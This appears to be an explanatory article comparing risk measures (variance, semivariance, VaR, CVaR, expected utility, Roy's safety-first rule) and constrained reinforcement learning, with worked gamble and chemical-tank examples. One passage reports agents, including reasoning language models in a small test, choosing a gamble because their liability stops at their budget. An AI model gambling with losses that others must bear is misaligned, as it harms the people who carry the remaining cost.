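# Is High Reward Variance a Safety Concern? Danger, Upside and Avoidance in Risk-Averse Decision Making

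## What variance measures and what counts as a safety concern

Risk-averse decision making is choice among uncertain options by someone who would rather have a sure amount than a gamble with the same average payoff. Investors practise it, and engineers build it into machines that learn from a numerical score. Many of their rules measure risk by variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Variance rises just as much when a large win becomes possible as when a large loss does, and it can be zero in a process that always ends in an accident. Anyone who wants to use high variance as a warning therefore has to know what produces it and what will happen instead if they avoid the high-variance option.

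### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. For example, a delivery robot might lose 1 point for every minute on the road and gain 10 points on arrival. Each of these scores is a reward, and the return is their total over the whole trip, so a three-minute trip has a return of 7. Many authors also discount later rewards, shrinking them by a fixed factor per step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, such as "take the bridge unless it is raining". The agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) also starts from this set-up.

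Now suppose traffic makes the trip last three minutes on half the days and seven on the other half. The return is 7 or 3, and its mean, the average weighted by probability, is 5. Both outcomes are 2 points from the mean, so the variance is 2 squared, or 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 2. It is easier to interpret because it is in points rather than squared points.

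The variance of the return can differ from the variance of the per-step reward. On an empty road, every trip takes three minutes and the return is always 7, so its variance is zero, even though the rewards along the way jump from −1 to +10. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *An Alternative to Variance* that older methods restrict the variance of the return, while some recent ones restrict the variance of the per-step reward as a stand-in. They object to the stand-in because when nothing is random, the return has no variance but the rewards usually still do.

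The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a lottery with an even chance of winning €100, which its holder values at €30. That €30 is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. She is risk averse because it is less than the lottery's mean payout of €50.

The EA Forum's *Risk aversion* distinguishes two possible reasons for such a preference. One is that money may be worth less to people the more of it they have, which is the usual explanation in economics. The other is pure risk aversion, which remains even when every payoff is measured in units of what the person actually values. An earlier version of the entry defined an option as riskier if its possible outcomes were more widely dispersed, meaning that they had higher variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes a cautious person as someone who tends to choose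 the option with the smallest probabilities of the worst outcomes. Dislike of dispersion and dislike of the worst outcomes are different attitudes, but they often lead to the same choice.

### The ticket and its mirror image

They need not. Take two gambles. The ticket pays 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its mirror image pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 80 with probability 0.1. The ticket's mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The mirror image's mean is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 18 − 8, which is also 10. For the variance, take each outcome's distance from 10, square it and weight it by its probability:

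| Gamble | Outcome | Probability | Distance from mean | Squared distance × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 | 0.9 | −10 | 90 |
| Ticket | 100 | 0.1 | +90 | 810 |
| Mirror image | 20 | 0.9 | +10 | 90 |
| Mirror image | −80 | 0.1 | −90 | 810 |

Both gambles have a variance of 900 and a standard deviation of 30. They are reflections of each other around the mean of 10 (subtracting any outcome of the ticket from 20 gives an outcome of the mirror image), and squaring the deviations from the mean removes the sign that distinguishes them. A person who knows only the mean and variance therefore can't tell which gamble is being offered, even though the ticket never leaves its holder poorer than before and the mirror image loses 80 one time in ten.

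### Three questions inside the word "risk"

Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five technical senses before turning to economists' measures: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of deciding with known probabilities. Usage also varies in research on safe machine learning. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that some work ties risk to the variance of the return, some to the worst outcome, and some to the probability of entering a bad state. Judging whether variance is a safety concern requires answering three questions separately.

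*How spread out are the outcomes?* Variance answers this one, and the answer is the same for the ticket and its mirror image.

How bad the bad outcomes are depends on the threshold someone chooses for "bad". The ticket pays nothing at worst, while the mirror image can lose 80. Measured against zero, only the mirror image has a bad outcome. Measured against a target of 15, perhaps because a bill of that size is due, the ticket falls short nine times in ten and the mirror image only once in ten, but by much more.

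*Can a forbidden condition occur?* Geibel and Wysotzki call such a condition an error state, meaning a state that is undesirable or dangerous to enter, such as a burst tank. They define the risk of a policy as the probability that following it ends in an error state. We can't answer this question from the payoffs of the two gambles alone. Suppose the forbidden condition is bankruptcy. A person with savings of 50 who accepts the mirror image goes bankrupt with probability 0.1. A person with savings of 200 cannot go bankrupt from a single play, even though the gamble has the same mean and variance for both people.

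A safety constraint is a required limit on a harm, kept separate from the reward, as in "deliver as fast as possible, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anyone". *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formal version, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second score, the cost, and the agent seeks the highest expected return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a threshold. In practice, an algorithm often multiplies any excess over the threshold by a weight and subtracts the result from the return, raising the weight for as long as the policy breaks the limit. García and Fernández also count upper limits on variance among the constraints that researchers impose. A variance limit is a constraint in the mathematical sense, but it protects people only where higher variance comes with more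 harm.

Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki argue that in general no policy can avoid error states completely, so the user should choose an acceptable probability and let the agent do as well as it can within that limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the threshold to zero for truly safety-critical uses, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Since costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the policy practically never incurs one, so a zero threshold on the average amounts to a prohibition. The right choice depends largely on whether the physical system allows a safe policy. If a sudden inflow can overfill a tank whatever the controller does, no policy satisfies a threshold of zero. If a safe policy does exist, a positive threshold permits avoidable accidents.

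### Chance and ignorance

Outcomes can vary because the world is random or because the decision maker does not know how the world works. Suppose a coin pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and everyone knows it is fair. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes that however many tosses people watch, they will never be more or less than 50% certain of heads on the next one. The resulting spread in payoffs is chance variance, which the literature classes as aleatoric uncertainty. If nobody knows the coin's bias, there is also ignorance variance (epistemic uncertainty), which watching more tosses reduces.

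The variance of one toss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of heads, so for the fair coin it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the other coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both cases equally likely. For the bettor, who doesn't know which, the probability of heads on the first toss is also 0.5, so the variance is also 0.25. Chance contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of this, whichever way the coin is biased. The other 0.09 comes from the bettor's ignorance of the bias. The true probability is 0.3 away from the bettor's estimate of 0.5, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. A long run of practice tosses would reveal the bias and remove the 0.09, but the 0.16 would remain.

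The two bets have the same variance on a single toss, but not over a hundred tosses. The total from the fair coin then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, because lucky and unlucky tosses largely cancel. The total from the unknown coin also has a mean of 50, but its standard deviation is about 30, because a mistake about the bias applies to every toss and so doesn't cancel.

The two kinds of variance also call for different responses. More data can remove ignorance, which is why *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) treats variance from ignorance as the kind that is useful for exploration. An agent learns by trying things it knows little about. A decision maker facing chance can only accept it, insure against it or choose differently. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) calls chance "inherent"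 uncertainty and ignorance "parametric" uncertainty, and it applies its variance criterion to the inherent kind.

The line between randomness and lack of knowledge is less firm than a coin toss suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict the landing better than chance, so the apparent randomness would be a gap in knowledge. The right label depends on the analyst's model. Outside textbooks, the two are nearly always mixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the only clear cases of known probabilities seem to be idealised dice and coins.

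### What declining an action leaves behind

Declining an action removes its outcomes, such as the loss of 80 in the mirror image, but whatever happens instead also has risks. Science Media Centre Spain's *Risk is a complex concept* gives the example of not evacuating a flood-prone area. A resident who stays home avoids the hazards of the road but is still exposed to the flood.

Sometimes the alternative is nearly as good. Luo and colleagues describe a maze in which the shortest way to the goal crosses one square with a random reward. A risk-averse agent takes a detour, whose return has no variance and only a slightly lower mean. Avoiding variance can do much more harm in other cases. Someone with no savings who owes 50 tomorrow and is offered the ticket for free is certain to default if they refuse it, even though their return of 0 has no variance. Accepting the ticket raises the variance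 to 900 and lowers the probability of default to 0.9.

Calling an action risky therefore means comparing it with a baseline, usually what happens if one does nothing. Doing nothing has its own distribution of outcomes, and in the debtor's case it leads to disaster.

### Why researchers took up variance

Variance entered the study of risk through finance. In the 1950s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Harry Markowitz and James Tobin used the standard deviation, or equivalently the variance, to measure how risky an investment is. An investor could then describe every portfolio by two numbers, its expected value and its riskiness, and decide how much of one to give up for the other. Researchers later carried the idea over to chains of decisions, where a common objective is

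expected return − β × variance of the return,

with β a positive number that the user picks. A larger β buys more steadiness at the price of a lower average.

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, say that variance penalties are still widely used because the user controls the trade-off directly through a single number, that number has a familiar meaning from portfolio theory, and the method doesn't require a model of the whole distribution of returns. In their case study of superconductor manufacturing, where buyers want a consistent product, one of their methods cut the standard deviation of the return by 63%. Tamar and colleagues give more practical reasons. Practitioners already use variance-based criteria, and people seem to understand variance well, whereas the main alternative at the time, an exponential utility function, requires a coefficient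 that nobody has much intuition for.

Estimating variance for a fixed policy is also fairly simple: you run the policy many times, record the returns, and average their squared distances from the mean. Finding the best policy under a limit on variance is harder. Tamar and colleagues cite proofs that many problems of this type are computationally intractable even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works. Their algorithm instead finds a policy that no small change improves. However hard the computation is, the formula above gives 10 − 900β for both the ticket and its mirror image.

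## How risk measures score a lottery ticket and its mirror image

With β set to 0.02, the score is mean − 0.02 × variance, so both gambles score 10 − 0.02 × 900 = −8. A sure 0 has no variance and scores 0, so anyone who follows the score turns down both gambles. Rejecting the mirror image is reasonable because it loses 80 one time in ten, but rejecting a free ticket that pays either 0 or 100 makes no sense.

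### A bigger prize can lower the score

One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. The ticket dominates the sure 0 because it has a 10% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays 0.

The violation occurs because doubling the prize doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. If the prize is X and the chance of winning stays at 0.1, the mean is 0.1X and the variance is 0.09X².

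| Prize | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.02 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2.8 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 5 | 225 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 900 | −8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90,000 | −1,700 |

The score peaks at a prize of about 28, so an investor who followed it would prefer a prize of 28 to one of 100. For any positive β, a large enough prize makes the score negative. A smaller β only raises that threshold, which is about 556 when β is 0.002.

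Combining mean and variance in a different way doesn't distinguish the two gambles. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) lists several alternatives, including a cap on variance and the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. Any cap either allows both gambles or excludes both, and both have a Sharpe ratio of 10/30, or 0.33. Over many steps, a variance penalty can even lead an agent to throw away money it has already won.

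### Markowitz's argument and its limits

Marschak described investors' preferences by indifference curves over mean and variance in 1938, according to Constantinides and Malliaris's history of portfolio theory. Markowitz (1952) made the full argument for variance in *Portfolio Selection*. He first considered the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, and rejected it because it never makes a diversified portfolio better than every undiversified one. Under that rule, the investor puts all their money into whichever security has the highest expected return.

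Penalising variance does lead investors to diversify, because splitting money between two portfolios of equal variance gives a mix with lower variance than either, unless their returns are perfectly correlated. The less the holdings move together, the lower the variance of the mix. Markowitz gives the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

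Near the end of the paper, he limited the claim to say that he thought the rule was more plausible for investment than for speculation. He also suggested that a taste for gambling might be connected with the third moment, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Unlike squaring, cubing keeps the sign of each deviation. The ticket's third moment is 0.9 × (−10)³ + 0.1 × 90³ = −900 + 72,900 = 72,000, and its mirror image's is −72,000.

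An investor who cares only about mean and variance never accepts a fair bet, one whose price equals its average payout, because the bet adds variance without changing the mean. The ticket is a fair bet at a price of 10. Markowitz pointed out that some fair bets become acceptable if the investor also cares about the third moment. His 1952 paper therefore already contained a measure that distinguishes the ticket from its mirror image, although he connected it with gambling rather than safety.

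### Counting only the bad side

Semivariance is a more direct fix. It is the average of (mean − outcome)², except that outcomes above the mean contribute zero. The ticket's only outcome below its mean of 10 is 0, so its semivariance is 0.9 × 10² = 90. The mirror image's only outcome below its mean is −80, so its semivariance is 0.1 × 90² = 810. Replacing variance with semivariance in the score gives 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8.2 for the ticket and 10 − 0.02 × 810 = −6.2 for the mirror image.

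Markowitz's 1959 book, also called *Portfolio Selection*, has a chapter on semivariance after the chapters that derive efficient portfolios from mean and variance. Variance is much easier to work with, because an investor can calculate a portfolio's variance from the variances and covariances of its parts. Semivariance depends on which outcomes of the whole portfolio fall below its mean, so calculating it generally requires the full joint distribution of the parts' returns.

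Semivariance around the mean doesn't solve the dominance problem either. If the prize rises to 1,000, the ticket's mean rises to 100, so the unchanged outcome of 0 is now 100 below the mean instead of 10. The semivariance is 0.9 × 100² = 9,000 and the score is 100 − 180 = −80, so the investor would again rather have nothing than a free ticket.

A fixed target avoids this. Peter Fishburn's 1977 work on below-target risk measures risk as the average of (t − outcome)^α over outcomes below a target t, with outcomes above t counted as zero. A larger prize cannot raise this number. When the target is 0, the ticket has no risk at any α, while the mirror image has an average shortfall of 8. For the person with a bill of 15 to pay, the ranking depends on α:

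| α | What it measures | Ticket | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance of falling short | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Average shortfall | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | Average squared shortfall | 202.5 | 902.5 |

The order switches at an α of about 1.2. Above that value, the mirror image's rare shortfall of 95 outweighs the ticket's frequent shortfall of 15. Choosing α means deciding how much worse one deep shortfall is than several shallow ones, which no calculation can settle.

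The simplest rule of this kind limits the chance of a loss. If the limit is 5%, the ticket passes because its chance of a loss is 0%, and the mirror image fails because its chance is 10%. But the rule doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so it would also exclude a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 1 and admit one with a 4% chance of losing a million.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

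Value at risk (VaR) gives the outcome at a chosen probability. If all cases are ranked from worst to best, VaR at 20% is the outcome where the worst 20% end. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 20% is the average outcome within that worst 20%. Both are payoffs here, so a negative number means a loss.

CVaR at 10% is 0 for the ticket, which pays 0 throughout its worst 10% of cases, and −80 for the mirror image, which loses 80 throughout its worst 10%.

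VaR can rank them the other way round. At 20%, the ticket's VaR is 0. The mirror image loses money in only 10% of cases, so its outcome at the 20% point is a gain, and its VaR is +20. An investor who ranked by VaR at 20% would choose the mirror image, even if the loss were 80 million, because VaR doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off. CVaR at 20% includes those losses because it averages the worst 20% of outcomes. For the mirror image, half of these are losses of 80 and half are gains of 20, so its CVaR is −30, against 0 for the ticket.

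### The coherence axioms

Mathematicians later asked what properties any sensible risk measure should have. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces this work to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. We can think of the risk ρ(X) of a position X as the money a regulator would require alongside it, so a higher ρ means more risk and a negative ρ means money to spare.

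- *Translation invariance:* ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c. Adding a sure amount c lowers the required money by c.
- *Monotonicity:* if X never pays less than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- *Subadditivity:* ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Merging two positions doesn't create extra risk.
- *Positive homogeneity:* ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any k ≥ 0. Doubling a position doubles its risk.

VaR, CVaR and the mean-variance score are all payoffs, so they need their signs reversed before the axioms apply.

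| Risk | Translation invariance | Monotonicity | Subadditivity | Positive homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.02 × variance − mean | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Standard deviation − mean | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| −VaR | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| −CVaR | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The ticket shows most of the failures. Adding a sure 50 to it leaves its variance at 900, which breaks translation invariance. Doubling both payoffs quadruples the variance to 3,600, when it should only double. Two copies of the same ticket are equivalent to one doubled ticket, so this also breaks subadditivity. Monotonicity, which is the dominance condition again, requires the ticket to be no riskier than a sure 0. But standard deviation − mean gives it a risk of 30 − 10 = 20, so the regulator would demand 20 from the holder of a ticket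 that cannot lose money.

VaR fails only subadditivity. Two independent mirror images at the 15% level are an example. Each loses money in 10% of cases, so each has a VaR of +20, for a total of 40. When the two are held together, at least one loses in 19% of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which is more than 15%, so the VaR of the pair is 20 − 80 = −60. A bank could hide this risk in its reports by placing the two gambles in separate departments.

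CVaR doesn't allow this. At the 15% level, each mirror image alone has a CVaR of about −47, for a total of about −93, while the pair held together has a CVaR of about −67. In general, neither gamble can average less over the pair's worst 15% of cases than over its own worst 15%, so the pair's CVaR can't be lower than the sum of the separate ones.

Not everyone needs to accept all four axioms. Positive homogeneity is the easiest to doubt, since a loss ten times as large may bankrupt someone who could easily bear the smaller one. Monotonicity is much harder to give up, and any penalty on variance or standard deviation violates it for some ticket with a small enough chance of a large enough prize.

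### What expected utility does with asymmetry

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a utility function u(x), which says how much an outcome x is worth to the person, and they assume that people choose the gamble with the highest average utility. The person is risk averse if u is concave, so that each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. A common example is exponential utility,

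u(x) = −exp(−ax),

where a larger a means stronger risk aversion. The certainty equivalent is then −(1/a) × ln(average of exp(−aX)).

With a = 0.02, the average of exp(−0.02X) is 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−2) = 0.914 for the ticket, so the certainty equivalent, −50 × ln(0.914), is about +4.5. For the mirror image, the average is 0.9 × exp(−0.4) + 0.1 × exp(1.6) = 1.099, and the certainty equivalent is about −4.7. So this person would pay up to 4.5 for the ticket and up to 4.7 to get out of the mirror image. They would never turn down a free ticket, because u rises with every extra unit of money.

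Expanding the logarithm in powers of a shows where variance comes in:

certainty equivalent ≈ mean − (a/2) × variance + (a²/6) × third moment.

The first three terms sum to 10 − 9 + 4.8 = 5.8 for the ticket and 10 − 9 − 4.8 = −3.8 for the mirror image. The fourth term subtracts about 1.4 from both, and later terms account for the rest of the difference from the exact values. A mean-variance score keeps only the first two terms of expected utility, so it gives both gambles +1 and leaves out the third term, which measures asymmetry.

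(The weight on variance in this formula is a/2, so a variance penalty of 0.02 matches a = 0.04 and not a = 0.02. With a = 0.04 the certainty equivalents are about +2.6 and −26, an even wider gap.)

Risk aversion alone doesn't determine whether a person prefers a higher or lower third moment. Concavity fixes the sign of the variance term, but the sign of the third-moment term depends on the third derivative of u, which is positive for exponential utility, zero for a quadratic and negative for some other concave functions. For example, a risk-averse person who owes 15 and has no use for anything beyond it might have u(x) = min(x, 15). Their average utility is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 from the ticket and 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 80 = 5.5 from the mirror image, so they choose the mirror image.

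In 1970, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when all risk-averse people must agree about two gambles with the same mean. They used the mean-preserving spread, a change that moves probability outwards from the middle of a distribution without moving the mean. Replacing the ticket's prize of 100 with an even chance of 80 or 120 is one such spread, and it raises the variance from 900 to 940. They proved that every risk-averse person finds one gamble at least as good as another with the same mean exactly when the second can be made from the first by such spreads. Any spread that changes the distribution raises its variance. The ticket and its mirror image have equal variances, so neither is a spread of the other, and risk-averse people can disagree about which is better.

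A gamble can have a higher variance than another without being a spread of it. If the mirror image's distances from its mean are shrunk by a tenth, it pays 19 or loses 71, and its variance drops to 729, below the ticket's 900. The person with exponential utility and a = 0.02 still prefers the ticket, valuing it at about +4.5 and the shrunken mirror image at about −1.4.

### When variance is enough

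Mean and variance are all a decision maker needs in two standard cases. One is when all the outcomes on offer are normally distributed. A normal distribution is symmetric, and its mean and standard deviation determine it completely, so every sensible measure ranks normal gambles with the same mean in the same order. CVaR at 10%, for instance, is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. With exponential utility, the expansion stops after the variance term, and mean − (a/2) × variance is the exact certainty equivalent.

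Totals of many small independent gambles come close to this. A hundred independent tickets and a hundred independent mirror images each have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300. CVaR at 10% is about 510 for the tickets and 450 for the mirror images. Relative to the standard deviation, that gap is much smaller than the one between 0 and −80 for single plays. This result depends almost entirely on independence. Markowitz warned that the law of large numbers doesn't carry over to portfolios because security returns are too closely correlated. If all hundred mirror images win and lose together, the holder in effect has one mirror image a hundred times as large.

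Even when gambles are independent, the normal approximation to their total isn't always accurate enough. The hundred mirror images lose money overall less than one time in a thousand, but the person with exponential utility still refuses them. Under this utility function, certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so the hundred together have a certainty equivalent of −470, a hundred times −4.7. The function puts enormous weight on totals far out in the lower tail, where the normal approximation is poor. Paul Samuelson's essay *Risk and Uncertainty* makes the broader point that someone who maximises expected utility can't in general also maximise the probability of a gain. He granted that a rule of picking whichever option is more likely to leave you better off has some surface appeal. With a single play, that rule picks the mirror image over the ticket, since the mirror image leaves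 its holder better off 90% of the time.

The other case is quadratic utility, u(x) = x − bx². Its average is mean − b × (variance + mean²), which depends only on the mean and variance. But a quadratic utility rises to a peak and then falls. With b = 0.02, the peak is at 25, and a payoff of 100 has a utility of 100 − 200 = −100, which is worse than receiving nothing. The dominance violation comes from the utility function itself, so quadratic utility is a convincing defence only when every possible outcome lies below the peak.

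Someone attached to variance can repair this with a construction from Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. They study a family of measures that includes mean-variance, CVaR and the exponential certainty equivalent as special cases. Each measure values a gamble X at

the maximum, over all sure amounts η, of η + average of u(X − η).

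This can be read as a person taking η for certain and valuing the rest with u. Choosing u(t) = t − 0.02t² gives back mean − 0.02 × variance, with the best η equal to the mean. However, the definition requires that u never fall, and this parabola falls once t passes 25. If we flatten it there, the mirror image still scores −8, because neither of its outcomes is more than 25 above its mean, but the ticket's score rises from −8 to about +1.4. This equals the best score in the prize table above, because the flattened measure scores the prize of 100 as if it were about 28. An agent that uses this measure still penalises spread, but never prefers having no ticket to a free one.

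### What tail measures cost

CVaR leaves out the upside almost completely. The ticket's CVaR at 10% is 0 whether the prize is 100 or a million. A sure 0 also has a CVaR of 0, so someone who maximised CVaR alone would have no reason to take a free ticket. In practice, people use CVaR alongside the mean. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe maximising the mean subject to a floor on CVaR, a problem with the same form as maximising the mean subject to a cap on variance. With a floor of −50, the ticket passes and its mirror image doesn't. Among the gambles that pass, a larger prize counts in full towards the mean.

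CVaR is also hard to estimate. With a thousand runs, an estimate of variance uses all of them, while an estimate of CVaR at 1% depends on the worst ten. Mortensen and Talebi study an agent that applies the risk measure at each step and can draw samples from a simulator. They find that the number of samples it needs for CVaR grows as 1/τ², where τ is the fraction of worst cases. People who worry about disasters want τ to be small, but going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% takes a hundred times as many samples.

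However, estimated variance can also miss a rare danger. If the mirror image lost money only one time in a thousand, a hundred trial plays would show no loss about 90% of the time. The estimated variance would then be 0, and the estimated CVaR would be +20. The analyst can't detect the risk of loss from those hundred results with any formula, and has to learn about it another way, such as from knowing how the gamble works.

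### When more spread improves the chance of survival

So far, extra spread has been harmless at best to a cautious person. That changes when the person mainly wants to stay above a line. A. D. Roy's "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" appeared in Econometrica (1952) in July, four months after Markowitz's article. Roy's rule is to make the chance of ending below a disaster level d as small as possible. When the investor knows only the mean and the standard deviation, and the mean is above d, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the chance of disaster is at most

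(standard deviation)² / (mean − d)².

The investor therefore picks the option with the largest (mean − d) / standard deviation, which is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the disaster level d. For normal outcomes, this ratio gives the exact ranking.

When the mean is above the disaster level d, less spread is safer. With d = 0 and a mean of +10, a standard deviation of 5 gives a ratio of 2 and a 97.7% chance of survival, while a standard deviation of 20 gives a ratio of 0.5 and a 69.1% chance. If the mean is −10 instead, the smaller standard deviation gives a ratio of −2 and a 2.3% chance of survival, and the larger one gives a ratio of −0.5 and a 30.9% chance. Anyone following the same rule now chooses the higher variance. A hospital ward that will run out of oxygen on the expected delivery schedule is in this position, and so was the debtor who owed 50 and had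 only the ticket.

Raising the standard deviation from 5 to 20 improves the chance of survival but also makes severe failures more likely. Roy's rule does not measure this, because it counts every outcome below d as equally bad. An outcome below −50 is practically impossible with a standard deviation of 5 but happens 2.3% of the time with 20, and CVaR at 10% falls from about −19 to about −45. Someone who cares how bad a failure is may therefore reasonably refuse a gamble that someone who cares only about survival should take.

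In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) found that an investor who follows Roy's rule doesn't always prefer positive skew, the ticket's kind of asymmetry, and that the preference depends on the time horizon, the expected return and the disaster level. For example, an investor following the rule would choose the ticket when the disaster level is d = 0 and the mirror image when it is d = 15.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, describe behaviour that looks like Roy's reversal but has a different cause. Their agent maximises total reward over a fixed number of rounds and must stop if its budget reaches zero. They prove that with a small budget and little time left, the agent gambles. If a long time is left, it plays safe instead, because going broke would mean losing many rounds of future reward.

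In one of their examples, the agent chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays 1, and a golden coin, which wins or loses 10 with equal chance. An agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play should start with gold, even though gold's mean is 0 and silver pays more on average with no risk. Working backwards from the last round gives an expected final budget of 6.875 if the agent starts with gold and 6.5 if it starts with silver.

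The agent gambles on gold because its liability is limited. With a budget of 1, it can lose only 1, so the other 9 of a loss of 10 never enters its total. Gambling doesn't improve its chance of survival, since silver keeps it in the game for certain and gold puts it out half the time. Under Roy's rule, the same agent would pick silver. Gold would raise the chance of survival only if silver also led to ruin, for instance if the agent also had to pay 2 in rent every round.

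Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried the coin game on five language models, in a small test that they don't present as statistically significant. With ten rounds to play, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed and silver when told to think as little as possible. The two models without a reasoning mode chose silver.

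If someone else must bear the remaining 9, limited liability puts that person's interests at odds with the agent's. A heavier penalty on the bad outcome has no effect, because the agent's loss already stops at its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the person in charge can steer the agent away from the dangerous action only by raising the reward for outcomes that action cannot produce, such as the silver coin's 1. They also show that when every available action can lead to the bad outcome, it may be impossible to find a reward that works.

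## A chemical tank that is dangerous with zero variance

Variance, semivariance and CVaR are all calculated from payoffs, so none of them can reflect a danger that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Geibel and Wysotzki studied a chemical feed tank with this kind of danger in a paper first published in 2005. They addressed the problem by scoring danger separately.

### Danger as a second score

In their set-up, an error state ends the episode. They define the risk of a policy as its probability of ending in such a state, and they estimate it by adding a second signal alongside the reward. This signal is 1 when an episode ends in an error and 0 at every other step, so its total is 1 for an episode with an error and 0 for an episode without one. The expected total is therefore the probability of an error. If 30 of 1,000 runs end in an error, the average total is 0.03.

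This matters in practice because reinforcement learning already has tools for estimating the expected total of a signal. A value function gives this estimate for every state, and the risk is a second value function. The agent can learn it one step at a time, since the risk of a state is the average risk of what follows. Suppose an action causes an overflow 1% of the time, leads to a state with a 5% risk 20% of the time, and otherwise leads to a safe state. Its risk is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02. Geibel and Wysotzki don't discount this signal, so an error on step 100 counts as much as one on step 1.

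The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk stays at or below a threshold ω. Their algorithm maximises

ξ × expected return − risk

and starts with ξ = 0, where only the risk counts. This tells the user whether any policy the algorithm can find meets the threshold. It then raises ξ step by step, which gives the return more and more weight, until the risk of some state goes above ω. The user chooses ω and never has to choose ξ.

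### The grid world

The first test is a 6-by-6 grid. The eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the far corner and the other is right beside the dangerous edges. Reaching a goal earns 1, every other step earns 0, and a discount factor of 0.9 favors reaching a goal quickly. On each move, the agent has a 21% chance of slipping in one of the three directions it did not choose. The threshold is 0.13.

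| Policy | Average value | Squares with risk above 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Least risk (ξ = 0) | 0.442 | 11 |
| Highest value (ξ = 4) | 0.46 | 13 |
| Highest value within the threshold (ξ = 0.64) | not reported | 11 |

The eleven unsafe squares are the error squares themselves, so by Geibel and Wysotzki's count two of the policies keep every other square below the threshold. The highest-value policy makes two more squares unsafe, (5, 2) and (2, 5). From those squares, it sends the agent along the dangerous edge to the nearer goal, while the constrained policy sends it to the farther one. Even the least risky policy gives up only about 4% of the value.

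Variance doesn't help choose between these policies. An agent that heads for the nearest error square earns 0 almost every time, and Geibel and Wysotzki found that such a policy has no higher variance than one that heads for a goal as fast as possible. The worst outcome doesn't help either, because it is a return of 0 under every policy.

The average return partly reflects danger in the grid, because an agent that falls off the edge never collects the reward of 1, but it doesn't reflect danger in the tank.

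### The tank

The tank collects liquid from other plants and feeds it to a distillation column, which separates two substances and works best when it receives a steady flow of 0.8. At each of 16 time steps the controller sets the outflow somewhere between 0.55 and 1.05, and the reward is −(outflow − 0.8)². The level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. It changes by the rule

new level = old level + 0.1 × (inflow − outflow).

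The inflow is random. On average it starts at 1.8, drops to 0.2 in the second half and recovers to 1.2 at the end.

A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets a reward of 0 at every step. Rewards are never positive, so this is the best possible return, and its variance is zero. But with average inflow, the tank level rises from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6, 0.67 and then 0.74, just below the ceiling of 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki give the inflow a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, with strong correlation between neighbouring steps. With those figures, the level is above the ceiling at the fourth step in about 30% of runs.

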